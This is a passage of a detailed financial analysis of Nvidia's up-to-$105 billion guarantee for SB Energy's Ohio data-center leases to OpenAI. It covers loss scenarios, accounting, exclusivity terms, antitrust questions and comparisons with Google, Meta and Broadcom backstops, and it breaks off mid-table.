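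In the early-failure case, OpenAI runs out of money shortly after the first buildings open. This limits Nvidia's payment, because SB Energy cannot claim for a loss in value on an unfinished building. Even if the two open phases were worthless, Nvidia would owe about $25 billion. It could owe more later if SB Energy finished other buildings and claimed on them. Nvidia could also lose the $1.5 billion it agreed to invest in SB Energy and the chip orders it expected for the rest of the site.

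If the strong-market failure has a 10% chance of happening, the slump 10% and the early failure 5%, Nvidia's expected payment is $7.6 billion, or about 7% of the cap. These probabilities are only illustrative. The slump accounts for about four-fifths of the expected payment, so doubling its probability to 20% would raise the total to $13.8 billion.

None of these figures include anything Nvidia might later recover from OpenAI or the profit it would already have made on chips sold for the site.

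### Could Nvidia afford to pay?

Nvidia has less than $105 billion in cash, but at its recent pace its operations would generate that much in under nine months. On 26 July it had $22.4 billion in cash and $34.1 billion in marketable debt securities, nearly all of them US Treasury debt. Its operations had generated $74.4 billion in cash over the previous six months.

| Nvidia's accounts | Amount | $105 billion as a share |
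|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable debt securities, 26 July | $56.6 billion | 186% |
| Operating cash flow, six months to 26 July | $74.4 billion | 141% |
| Shareholders' equity, 26 July | $229.0 billion | 46% |
| Operating income, three months to 25 October | $77.5 billion | 135% |

At the pace of early 2026, Nvidia's operations would take about eight and a half months to bring in $105 billion of cash. Paying the whole cap would reduce shareholders' equity, the value of everything Nvidia owns minus everything it owes, by almost half before any tax savings.

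Nvidia's equity had grown to an estimated $266 billion by 25 October, which would put the cap at about 40% of equity. This estimate adds the quarter's net profit of $65.3 billion to July's equity and subtracts the $28.1 billion returned to shareholders. It ignores smaller changes, such as pay in company stock.

Nvidia is spending this money rather than keeping it to cover the Ohio guarantee. In the six months to July, it spent $39.0 billion buying back its own shares, $6.3 billion on dividends and $42.4 billion on shares in other companies. Together, these exceeded its operating cash flow, and it borrowed $25 billion in June.

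Nvidia could free up some cash by stopping its share buybacks, which it can do at any time. In October it still had board approval to repurchase $227.3 billion of shares, more than twice the Ohio cap. If the lease failed, Nvidia could also defer its decision for up to a year, which would give it time to find the money.

The comparison with 2026 profits is only a rough guide, because Nvidia is unlikely to pay anything before 2028 and could be much larger or much smaller by 2032.

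### Why the losses would come together

Nvidia has guaranteed the leases of one very large tenant, so it can't spread its risk like an insurer that uses premiums from houses in many cities to pay for a few fires. Its own income also depends on the same industry as the tenant, so the worst case for the guarantee would probably coincide with a bad period for the rest of Nvidia's business.

Data centers brought in 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter, or $107.6 billion of $115.8 billion. Kress has estimated that the leading AI labs will account for about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). If that counts only the labs' own purchases, Nvidia depends on them for more than that share, because cloud companies also buy its chips to serve them.

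If a slump cut Nvidia's revenue to half its October level and lower prices reduced its gross margin from 75% to 50%, with operating expenses unchanged, operating income would fall from $77.5 billion a quarter to about $20 billion. The $62 billion payment in the slump case would equal more than nine months of operating income, compared with less than two and a half months at the October level. Nvidia could probably still pay, but it would have to cut its buybacks or borrow.

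Nvidia's investments would also lose value. By late July it owned about $99 billion of stakes in other companies, up from $40 billion in January. These included the $30 billion it had put into OpenAI. Gains from holding and selling stakes added $23.7 billion to its profit over the six months, about a sixth of its pre-tax income. If the stakes lost half their value, Nvidia would lose about $49 billion, nearly as much as the payment to SB Energy. It also could not quickly sell all of them to raise cash, because restrictions limited when it could sell $36.9 billion of the shares.

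Some of Nvidia's other contracts would cost it more in a slump. It has promised to rent computing from smaller cloud companies that buy its chips, but those companies can sell it to other customers if they find a better price. They probably will in a strong market, which would shrink Nvidia's bill, but Nvidia has to take more of the computing itself when the market is weak. It has also signed leases on data centers that it expects to pass on to other companies, which would be harder when fewer companies need the space.

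Nvidia buys parts long before it sells finished products, so it could be left with stock it cannot sell. This happened on a smaller scale in the first half of its 2026 fiscal year, when it recorded costs of $3.2 billion for inventory and $3.1 billion for excess purchase obligations.

OpenAI's promise to repay Nvidia would do little to offset these losses, because if a slump bankrupted OpenAI, SB Energy would be paid before Nvidia.

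Nvidia's shareholders should probably worry more about the slump case than the slump's share of the expected loss suggests. A $62 billion payment would hurt Nvidia much more after its income had collapsed than it would today. But if OpenAI failed while its rivals prospered, Nvidia would probably keep selling chips to those rivals, and its stakes in some of them might rise in value.

### What the $530 billion total includes

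The commitments in Nvidia's July-quarter report add up to about $530 billion, but only $108.5 billion of that is guarantees. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* counts the full amount as guarantees, which suggests that Nvidia could owe five times the Ohio cap if its customers failed.

| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
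| Parts and manufacturing capacity | $279 billion | As suppliers deliver, mostly by January 2029 |
| Computing from smaller cloud companies | $36 billion | If those companies do not sell it to others |
| Cloud services for Nvidia's own research | $29 billion | As it uses the contracts |
| Data-center leases for its own use | $25 billion | Over terms of up to 20 years |
| Data-center leases it expects to pass on | $20 billion | Over about 15 years, unless another company takes over |
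| Investments in other companies | $25 billion | As the companies meet certain conditions |
| Equipment and facilities | $8 billion | Mostly by January 2027 |
| Ohio guarantee | Up to $105 billion | If OpenAI defaults |
| Older guarantees for cloud companies | Up to $3.5 billion | If those companies default |
| Total | $530.5 billion | |

More than half of the total is for supplies that Nvidia needs to make its products. If it spends $279 billion on memory and manufacturing and sells the resulting chips at its usual margins, it will make a large profit. It may also be able to cancel or reschedule some of the orders. A payment to SB Energy would give Nvidia nothing to sell, although Nvidia would have to pay only if OpenAI defaulted.

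The total therefore combines likely spending with the maximum cost of events that may never happen. It roughly measures how much Nvidia has staked on the growth of AI, but it greatly overstates what Nvidia could lose. For example, Nvidia would lose the full $279 billion only if every part it had ordered proved worthless and it could not cancel any of the orders.

Most of Nvidia's current supply contracts will be over by the time the guarantee is near its peak. Nvidia expected to pay about $267 billion of the supply commitments by January 2029, when only the first Ohio buildings might be open. But it keeps signing new contracts, and its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to its July-quarter report and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

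In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. That is only $10 billion above the earlier total, although supply commitments alone had grown by $111 billion. The two totals must cover different things, so we can't use them to measure how fast Nvidia's obligations are growing.

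By 25 October, the most Nvidia could owe under its guarantees had risen modestly to $118 billion, EconoTimes reported, and Nvidia had paid nothing. The Ohio cap was still $105 billion, so guarantees for other companies must have grown from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

### Why the guarantee is not a $105 billion debt

Nvidia may never owe anything under the guarantee, so US accounting rules treat the maximum payment differently from the value of the promise.

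A company that guarantees another's obligations generally records a liability equal to the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an independent company would charge to take on the same risk. It may have to record a larger liability as losses become more likely. It must disclose the most it might have to pay, usually in the notes to its accounts. Investors can therefore find the $105 billion in Nvidia's report even though its balance sheet does not include a debt of that size.

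In the example above, the expected payment was $7.6 billion. An independent guarantor would probably charge more, because it would also want to be paid for the risk of a much larger loss in a slump. Nvidia might then record a liability of perhaps $10 billion while disclosing a maximum of $105 billion. The liability it actually records could be quite different.

The Ohio guarantee also came too late to be included in the $91.3 billion of liabilities on Nvidia's 26 July balance sheet. Nvidia signed it on 17 August, three weeks after the quarter ended, and described it in the notes because investors would want to know about it.

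Nvidia could also account for the Ohio guarantee as it does its older promises to back $3.5 billion of cloud companies' leases. It classifies those as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone else defaults. It records them at fair value and reports changes in that value as gains or losses. At the end of July, Nvidia considered their fair value insignificant. The cloud companies had also put $712 million in escrow, enough to cover about a fifth of the maximum loss.

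If Nvidia treats the Ohio guarantee in the same way, trouble at OpenAI could reduce Nvidia's profit long before OpenAI missed a rent payment. Suppose OpenAI's finances worsened and the fair value of Nvidia's obligation rose from $10 billion to $30 billion in one quarter. Nvidia would report a $20 billion loss on the guarantee without paying SB Energy anything. If OpenAI recovered, Nvidia could report a gain.

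Hudson Labs, an investment research firm, counts the Ohio guarantee among Nvidia's off-balance-sheet obligations and calls its scale unprecedented. Nvidia disclosed the cap and the number of gigawatts, but not the formula for calculating losses. Without that formula, outsiders cannot check the fair value Nvidia eventually chooses.

A cautious investor can add the cap to Nvidia's debt. Nvidia owed bondholders $33.4 billion in July, so the total would be about $138 billion, roughly four times as much. That total is less than a year of Nvidia's operating cash flow at the pace of early 2026.

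### What rating agencies and credit investors have said

S&P rates Nvidia AA, two steps below its highest rating. On 25 November it placed Nvidia on CreditWatch with negative implications, which means it might lower the rating. It cited governance, after Huang's removal and sudden return as chief executive, according to trend.at's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026).

S&P was unsure whether Nvidia's board was independent enough and whether the company relied too heavily on Huang. *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch* (Faisal, 2026) reported that a downgrade could come within 90 days and would probably be one step, to AA-. S&P said this assumed that no investigation or new revelation would damage Nvidia's reputation or business.

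The warning is weak evidence about the Ohio guarantee, because S&P was responding to a crisis in Nvidia's management three months after Nvidia announced the deal. But a board that supervises its chief executive poorly may also be slow to question a guarantee of this size, or a proposal to extend it to the rest of the campus.

Nvidia's shares fell more than 7% on the news, putting the company on course to lose over $250 billion in market value. That is more than twice the most it could lose in Ohio under the current cap.

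In July, before Nvidia signed the guarantee, the annual premium for insuring its debt against default was 82 basis points. That implies a default risk of about 1.4% a year, under the common assumption that investors would recover 40% of their money after a default. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also want a profit.

A cut in Nvidia's rating to AA- would make little difference to SB Energy's lenders, since AA- is still six steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. A slump that weakened both Nvidia's and OpenAI's credit would be a bigger worry, because the guarantee would be worth less just when the lenders needed it. Even then, Nvidia's finances would have to deteriorate a great deal before the lenders had reason to doubt that it could pay.

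## What does Nvidia get in return?

Nvidia gets a site where its rivals cannot sell AI chips. A binding contract reserves the guaranteed buildings for Nvidia's computing designs for at least 20 years. Nvidia also expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue each time OpenAI fills the buildings with equipment, but this is only a forecast, and Nvidia would probably have made some of those sales without the guarantee.

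### The exclusivity clause

Under the guaranty, the buildings will use only "NVIDIA reference architecture" for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. A reference architecture is a standard design for fitting chips, networking and other equipment together. In its quarterly report, Nvidia says it receives this exclusivity "in exchange for the guarantees, subject to limited exceptions". Nvidia does not mention a fee in that description.

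Nvidia redacted the text around the clause in the public copy, so outsiders don't know what the exceptions are. They could cover something minor, such as storage, or let OpenAI run some of its own chips. The design planned for Ohio, called DSX, includes ordinary processors and networking as well as GPUs, so the clause may also shut out companies that don't compete with Nvidia in AI chips.

The clause will matter most when OpenAI replaces its first machines. Early reports of the deal already assumed that OpenAI would start with Nvidia's hardware. But in 2033, say, OpenAI might want to switch to a cheaper supplier, and the clause would limit it to buying newer Nvidia equipment or keeping the old machines running. The published text doesn't oblige OpenAI to buy a second set, but unless the redacted terms protect it, OpenAI will have less bargaining power on price for these buildings.

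OpenAI is not a party to the guaranty, so its own promise to use Nvidia's equipment is probably in the lease or the separate letter agreement. The companies have not published either document.

It is also unclear whether the exclusivity would continue if a higher credit rating for OpenAI ended the guaranty early, say in 2031. If it did, Nvidia would keep its exclusivity at the site for most of two decades at no further risk. Otherwise, OpenAI could become free to choose its chips by improving its credit. The promise of "not less than" 20 years fits continued exclusivity better, but the redacted text may provide otherwise.

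### Does it cover the whole campus?

Burke wrote that Nvidia had secured all 8 IT-GW for its own chips. The announcements support this, since both Nvidia and Kirkland & Ellis call Nvidia the exclusive provider at PORTS-Pike without limiting the exclusivity to the first half.

The published contract is narrower. Its exclusivity clause applies only to the property each guaranty covers, and the signed guaranties cover 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity. Nvidia also counts the other 3.75 gigawatts as business it could add by extending its support. It would have little reason to count them that way if it were already the only permitted supplier there. OpenAI may therefore still be free to use other chips in that remaining capacity, at least until Nvidia guarantees it.

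Nvidia has an option to guarantee the second half, which its quarterly report rounds to 3.8 gigawatts. Exercising the option would expose Nvidia to more risk, but the option is valuable because it would probably bring more exclusivity. The public documents do not show whether OpenAI could ask AMD or Broadcom to guarantee the second half before Nvidia decides.

### Commitments and opportunities

One generation of equipment for the Ohio data center would be about 1.5 million GPUs. If Nvidia delivered them evenly over 2028, 2029 and 2030, it would receive $50 billion to $67 billion in revenue a year. That is about 11% to 14% of its annual revenue at the pace of the October quarter. Ohio would be a very large order even for Nvidia, but the company does not depend on it.

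NVIDIA also estimates its business with OpenAI across all sites at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, or about 16 if it extends the Ohio guarantee. It values the opportunity "at these levels" at roughly $600 billion, without making clear which level it means. At the revenue per gigawatt that NVIDIA expects in Ohio, 12 gigawatts would bring in $424 billion to $565 billion and 16 gigawatts would bring in $565 billion to $753 billion. The $600 billion therefore seems to assume the extension.

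Nvidia is unlikely to equip the whole campus by 2030 if construction continues through 2032. Most of the $600 billion would come from other sites, since the first half of the Ohio campus accounts for only 4.25 of the 12 gigawatts.

| What Nvidia gets | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use of the guaranteed buildings | 4.25 IT-GW for at least 20 years | Commitment, with limited exceptions |
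| Right to guarantee more of the campus | About 3.8 gigawatts | Option, which Nvidia alone can use |
| First set of equipment in Ohio | $150–200 billion | Nvidia's estimate |
| Each later replacement in Ohio | $150–200 billion | Opportunity |
| OpenAI's use of Nvidia equipment at all sites through 2030 | About 12 gigawatts | "Existing and planned commitments" |
| The same, with an extension in Ohio | About 16 gigawatts, or roughly $600 billion | Opportunity |

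The 12 gigawatts cover "existing and planned commitments", but NVIDIA did not say how much of each. An existing commitment might be a signed order, while a planned one is something OpenAI has yet to promise.

### The stake in SB Energy

Nvidia's $1.5 billion investment also gives it a stake in SB Energy, but the joint announcement didn't include the size of the stake or the company's valuation. As hypothetical examples, Nvidia would own 5% of SB Energy if the company were worth $30 billion after the investment, and 2.5% if it were worth $60 billion.

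NVIDIA said it would invest the money "now". That does not rule out a later investment, and The Information reported that NVIDIA would invest a second $1.5 billion if SB Energy lists its shares.

The stake in SB Energy is a small part of what Nvidia gets. If SB Energy doubled in value, Nvidia would gain $1.5 billion, about 1% of the revenue it expects from one generation of equipment. The investment probably matters more to SB Energy, which needs the money for construction.

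### AMD, Broadcom and OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI has spent the past year trying to depend less on Nvidia. As of 20 August, according to Burke, it had agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs and had commissioned roughly 10 gigawatts of custom chips it is designing with Broadcom. The AMD deal includes warrants, which give OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a set price, so OpenAI profits if AMD's share price rises.

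The Ohio clause leaves both deals in place, but OpenAI will have to put those 16 gigawatts of chips somewhere else. The guaranteed half of the campus could have held about 70% of AMD's 6 gigawatts.

How much this hurts the rivals depends on whether OpenAI can find and pay for enough other sites. Its plans with the three suppliers come to about 28 gigawatts, including the 12 from Nvidia. At Huang's figure of $50 billion to $60 billion for a complete gigawatt, they would cost $1.4 trillion to $1.7 trillion. In July, OpenAI expected to spend $856 billion on computing through 2030. These figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI rents much of its computing and can spread the cost over later years. Still, OpenAI may well have to delay or shrink some of these plans, and it is more likely to finish the ones that lenders will finance.

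Burke made a similar argument, calling the guarantee a purchase of exclusivity and concluding that credit now partly decides which chips OpenAI uses. AMD's warrants give OpenAI a reason to want AMD to succeed, but they do not help a landlord borrow money for a building. Burke also argued that no other chipmaker had offered such support for land and power on this scale. Broadcom has also lent its credit to a customer, through a $42 billion guarantee for Anthropic's chips, but that guarantee did not cover a site.

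OpenAI also gives something up, because it could not use its own chips in the guaranteed buildings unless the exceptions allow it. This would matter more if those chips turn out well. In August, the CODEW's *Daily Tech Briefing* (2026) carried a claim that OpenAI's inference chip, which runs finished models for users, is more power-efficient than Nvidia's. A single report of a claim is weak evidence, but a chip that needed 20% less power for the same work would let OpenAI do 25% more work with the same electricity.

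### One generation's profit beside a plausible loss

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, meaning it kept that share of its revenue as gross profit after paying to make its products. At that margin, one generation of equipment on the first 4.25 IT-GW would bring in $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit, more than the $105 billion cap.

The table roughly estimates this profit under the three hypothetical OpenAI failures used earlier to estimate Nvidia's losses. It assumes that OpenAI has paid for one generation of equipment in every building that has opened. In the early failure, only two of the nine phases are open.

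| | Strong market, 2032 | AI slump, 2032 | Early failure, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment sold | $150–200 billion | $150–200 billion | $33–44 billion |
| Gross profit at 74.8% | $112–150 billion | $112–150 billion | $25–33 billion |
| Nvidia pays under the guarantee | $8.5 billion | $62 billion | $11 billion |
| Gross profit left | $104–141 billion | $50–88 billion | $14–22 billion |

Nvidia comes out ahead in all three cases. Burke similarly estimated that one generation would return two to five times Nvidia's exposure, but he compared the exposure with revenue and put it at $42 billion to $85 billion. With gross profit and the actual cap, the ratio is 1.1 to 1.4.

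Both calculations count every chip Nvidia sells in Ohio as a result of the guarantee, but Nvidia would have made some of those sales anyway. OpenAI might have installed the same machines at another site, or Microsoft might have leased the Ohio campus and filled much of it with Nvidia's chips. If chips were scarce, Nvidia could have sold them to someone else.

Only the additional sales can pay for the guarantee. In the earlier example, Nvidia's expected payment was $7.6 billion, which it would earn back if 5% to 7% of one generation's sales were additional. It would need 41% to 55% to cover the $62 billion payment in a slump, and 70% to 94% to cover the full cap.

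At least 7% of the sales probably would not have happened without the guarantee. OpenAI would have struggled to finance a campus of this size by itself, and Google might have taken the site instead and filled much of it with its own chips. A share above 50% is much harder to defend while Nvidia has plenty of other customers. The guarantee therefore looks like a good bet on average, but Nvidia could easily regret it in a slump.

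The calculation leaves out several other things:

- **Later generations.** Each full replacement would add another $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit at today's prices and margin, and the clause makes these sales more likely to go to Nvidia.
- **Lower margins.** By 2028 competition may have forced Nvidia to cut its prices. At a 50% margin, one generation would bring in $75 billion to $100 billion, less than the cap.
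- **Operating costs and taxes.** Nvidia has to pay for research and staff out of its gross profit. Its tax rate was 16.5% in the first half of the fiscal year.
- **Unpaid equipment.** If Nvidia let OpenAI pay for the chips over several years, it could lose some of the sale price as well as paying on the guarantee.
- **Nvidia's own money.** Some of OpenAI's payments may come from cash that Nvidia invested in it, which raises the question of circular financing.

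### Antitrust concerns

No regulator or rival appears to have publicly challenged the Ohio clause. The antitrust complaints reported since August raise a similar issue, but they concern smaller cloud companies. Nvidia was supporting these customers financially while allegedly controlling what they did with its chips.

On 28 August, The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) reported that Nvidia had paused such deals. Three days later, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that the financing could expose Nvidia to an antitrust lawsuit.

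Nvidia denied pausing the program, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The article also relayed a claim that Nvidia had told cloud companies they could lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. If true, that restriction would differ from the one in Ohio, where Nvidia limits which chips a tenant can use.

US law does not ban exclusive contracts outright. Courts generally look at how much of the market a contract closes to competitors, how long it lasts and whether the seller is already dominant. The twenty-year term and Nvidia's position as by far the largest seller of AI chips would count against Nvidia. In its favor, the guaranteed buildings make up only about 15% of the 28 gigawatts that OpenAI has discussed with its three suppliers, and a smaller share of all AI data centers.

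There seems to be no antitrust complaint about the Ohio deal for Nvidia to answer, but its general defense of the deal would be relevant to one. Nvidia says that it will support only a few exceptional sites and that customers will keep securing the "vast majority" of the land, power and buildings for its equipment themselves. That would limit how much of the market Nvidia closed off. But Burke expects other AI companies to ask for similar guarantees, and thinks Nvidia could use them wherever it faces strong competition. If Nvidia backed several campuses on these terms, the arrangement would be harder to defend than it is for one.

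The Justice Department is reportedly investigating another Nvidia deal, its $13 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia*, the investigation includes concerns about pressure on customers. In November, Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* reported a separate concern that supplier-backed purchases could inflate demand and leave companies with too much debt. A regulator worried about that would care more about the size of the guarantee than about which chips OpenAI installs.

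## How does the deal compare with other guarantees for AI data centers?

Nvidia's Ohio guarantee is more than twice as large as all the guarantees Google had signed for other companies' data centers by the end of September 2026 combined, and it could last longer. But Google, Broadcom, Meta and Nvidia had made similar promises before August. Google and Broadcom had both used their credit to help a single AI lab, Anthropic, get buildings and chips.

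Depending on the guarantee, the guarantor may agree to pay a tenant's rent, buy unsold computing capacity, make up a loss in a property's value, or repay a loan.

### What each type of guarantee would cost

Suppose a tenant rents a data center for $1 billion a year and fails with ten years left on its lease. The landlord still owes $6 billion on its construction loan. The highest offers for the building are $600 million a year from a new tenant and $4.5 billion from a buyer.

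A company that had guaranteed the full rent would owe $1 billion a year. If it sublet the building to the new tenant, it would lose $400 million a year, or $4 billion over the rest of the lease. The landlord would lose nothing, because the guarantor would cover the whole fall in rent.

If the company had guaranteed a minimum value of $7 billion, it would owe $2.5 billion after a sale. The landlord would end up with $7 billion, enough to repay its lenders and keep $1 billion. If the company had guaranteed only the loan, it would owe $1.5 billion. The lenders would be repaid in full, but the landlord would lose its own investment.

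A promise to buy unused capacity can cost the guarantor money even if nobody defaults. If customers bought only 60% of a data center's computing capacity, the guarantor would have to buy the other 40%, but it could then use that capacity.

The Ohio guarantee mainly protects a minimum value, although Nvidia may also owe some lease and power costs while a building has no paying tenant.

### Google's guarantees of other companies' rent

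Google's first big guarantee was for TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner that was turning a site in western New York into an AI data center. The tenant was Fluidstack, a start-up that rents data centers and runs them for AI companies. In August 2025 Google agreed to cover $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's lease obligations, according to Fortune (2025). Fluidstack then took more space, and Google's guarantee rose to $3.2 billion, according to *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley.

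A month later, Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's ten-year, $3 billion contract with another miner, Cipher, and got the right to buy 5.4% of Cipher's shares, according to Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025). Google also backed $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a site in Abernathy, Texas, where TeraWulf and Fluidstack are partners, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

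Anthropic will use the computing at all three sites. It pays Fluidstack, which pays the companies that own the buildings. If Fluidstack fails to pay at the New York site, Google can either cover the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the project's debt. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study by the AI research group Epoch AI, traced five such projects with a combined IT capacity of 1.43 gigawatts and about $15.2 billion of debt.

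The early guarantees covered much less than the total rent. Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of the $6.7 billion that TeraWulf expected from its three ten-year leases in New York. That equaled the project's debt, and Google's $1.3 billion guarantee at Abernathy also matched the debt there. Google seems to have guaranteed roughly what the lenders needed and left the developers' profits at risk.

A later deal with the developer Hut 8 was more generous. Google must make all the payments on a 15-year lease if Fluidstack defaults, and neither side can cancel if construction is badly delayed, according to Wallstreetcn's *Google's Off-Balance Sheet Guarantees Surge Sixfold in Nine Months to $43.8 Billion* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Hut 8 valued the lease at $7 billion, plus $2 billion for electricity and other costs. Insiders called the deal an exception that Google was unlikely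 to repeat.

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio is capped at about $24.7 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. That is far more than Google promised in its first deal, with TeraWulf in New York, which comes to about $8.5 billion per gigawatt. It is somewhat less than Google promised in its most generous deal, the Hut 8 lease, which comes to about $29 billion per gigawatt before the other costs.

Moody's and Fitch rated TeraWulf's $3.2 billion of bonds Ba2 and BB, near the top of the junk range, despite Google's support, although investors placed more than $10 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). The bonds pay 7.75%. Epoch AI suggests that investors were worried about construction delays and about the limits on Google's support, which starts only when each lease begins.

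Nvidia's guaranty also generally starts when a lease begins, so SB Energy's lenders may charge for the same risk. Fitch has since given some Google-backed projects investment-grade ratings, and one of its analysts said the firm relied heavily on Google's guarantees. Google backs both groups of projects, so the difference probably comes from the terms of each deal. Lenders to the Ohio project will likewise need to study the redacted contract as well as Nvidia's rating.

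Alphabet, Google's parent, had signed $48.0 billion of these guarantees by 30 September 2026, up from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter analysis of Alphabet's quarterly filing. The guarantees run for up to 15 years. Alphabet had promised another $27.7 billion but not yet signed it, including $10 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

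Google's reason for taking this risk resembles Nvidia's. The buildings it backs give Anthropic somewhere to put Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Two people familiar with Google's decisions told The Information that the company had calculated that future TPU revenue would far exceed what the guarantees might cost. Google also received warrants from some of the developers, though not from Hut 8, so it can profit if their shares rise. The TeraWulf warrants could give it a 14% stake in that company.

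Alphabet's accounts include one of the few public estimates of what such guarantees are worth. At the end of June, Alphabet could have owed up to $43.8 billion under its guarantees, but it valued the obligation at $815 million, less than 2% of the maximum. The same percentage of Nvidia's $105 billion would be about $2 billion. Nvidia's figure should probably be higher, because Alphabet's guarantees cover about ten projects, while Nvidia's depends on one tenant with large losses. Alphabet's estimate also depends on its own assumptions about how likely the tenants were to default and how much it could recover.

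Nvidia had guaranteed rent for AI cloud companies before the Ohio deal. Those guarantees to the companies' landlords total $3.5 billion and run for five to seven years. The cloud companies put money in escrow, but Nvidia mentions no escrow in its quarterly report's description of the Ohio guarantee.

### Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing

In September 2025, CoreWeave announced an order from Nvidia initially worth $6.3 billion. Through 13 April 2032, Nvidia must buy any capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to other customers, Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters. Nvidia said the agreement would ensure that computing was available when needed, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

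This protects CoreWeave from having idle machines. Its lenders benefit indirectly, because CoreWeave will have some income even if its customers leave. But Nvidia has not promised to repay the lenders.

Nvidia's $36 billion of agreements with AI cloud companies work in a similar way, and under some conditions they also give Nvidia a share of the revenue when those companies sell the computing to others. Nvidia may have to pay under these agreements even if no one defaults, so they are more sensitive to an ordinary fall in demand than the Ohio guarantee is. Nvidia would owe nothing under the Ohio guarantee if OpenAI left half its machines there idle for years, as long as OpenAI kept paying its rent.

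### Meta's guarantees on its own campuses

Meta's guarantee for Hyperion, its Louisiana campus, has the same name as Nvidia's contract but a different purpose. Meta is both tenant and guarantor, so the guarantee doesn't add a second company's credit.

Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl own the campus through a joint venture, in which Meta keeps a 20% stake. The venture was raising over $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Seal $30 Billion Private Capital Deal for AI* (2025). Meta's leases initially last four years, with options to extend. Lenders could not safely make a long loan on four years of rent, so Meta promised a capped payment if it left during the first 16 years of operations and certain conditions were met. The payment would be based on the value of the campus at the time.

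The guarantee let Meta borrow heavily while staying free to leave. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, and the deal's structure kept the debt off Meta's books.

Meta used a similar arrangement in 2026 for a campus it is developing with BlackRock in El Paso, Texas. The guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time, and the project has $12.5 billion of debt. Since the two amounts are close, the parties apparently meant the guarantee to protect the lenders. Meta can extend its four-year leases four times, for a total of 20 years.

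Meta can have to pay on its guarantee if it declines to renew a lease, whereas Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults. Meta has more control over whether it ever has to pay, because it can choose to stay in the building, while Nvidia cannot make OpenAI earn enough to keep paying rent.

### Broadcom's guarantee of Anthropic's chip debt

Broadcom's June 2026 guarantee is the closest earlier case of a chip supplier backing one AI lab. A special-purpose company bought racks of TPUs, which Broadcom helps Google design, and leased them to Anthropic for five years. The racks provide more than a gigawatt of computing in total. Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion in a quarterly report that did not name the customer, but Apollo, which led the financing, identified Anthropic in a joint announcement (Apollo, 2026).

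If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then pays whatever the covered lenders are still owed, according to Quartz (2026). Broadcom's filing describes a guarantee of lease obligations, and Quartz calls the agreement residual value support. But the agreement works much like a loan guarantee, because the unpaid debt determines how much Broadcom pays.

The special-purpose company raised $34.5 billion of debt, and Broadcom's guarantee covers $30 billion of it. The largest covered part, $24 billion, pays 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee pays 8.5%. The difference of 2.75 percentage points amounts to $660 million a year in interest on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this difference as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's support, because the covered lenders are also repaid first.

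The covered debt is $1 billion more than Broadcom's maximum exposure, possibly because of timing. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so Anthropic could repay part of the early debt before the company borrows the last of it.

Broadcom's commitment is large for a company of its size. Campbell and Pau wrote in The Information that Broadcom was following Nvidia's example without Nvidia's financial resources. At its early 2026 pace, Broadcom would need about nine months to generate $29 billion in cash from its operations, slightly longer than Nvidia would need to generate $105 billion. Broadcom also owed $66.7 billion, about twice as much as Nvidia.

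Broadcom's $42 billion guarantee for Anthropic's chips seems to be part of a separate, later deal, because the unguaranteed part of the financing was much larger and paid a higher rate than in the earlier one. If so, Broadcom has promised a total of up to $71 billion for one customer, about two-thirds of what Nvidia has promised for OpenAI in Ohio.

### The guarantees side by side

| Promise | Guarantor and date | Who benefits | Size | Length | When the guarantor pays |
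|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | Google, August 2025 | TeraWulf and its lenders | $3.2 billion | 10-year leases | Fluidstack stops paying |
| Rent | Google, September 2025 | Cipher and its lenders | $1.4 billion | 10-year contract | Fluidstack stops paying |
| Rent | Alphabet, all signed by September 2026 | Data-center developers and their lenders | $48.0 billion | Up to 15 years | A tenant defaults |
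| Rent | Nvidia, by January 2026 | Landlords of AI cloud companies | $3.5 billion | 5 to 7 years | A cloud company defaults |
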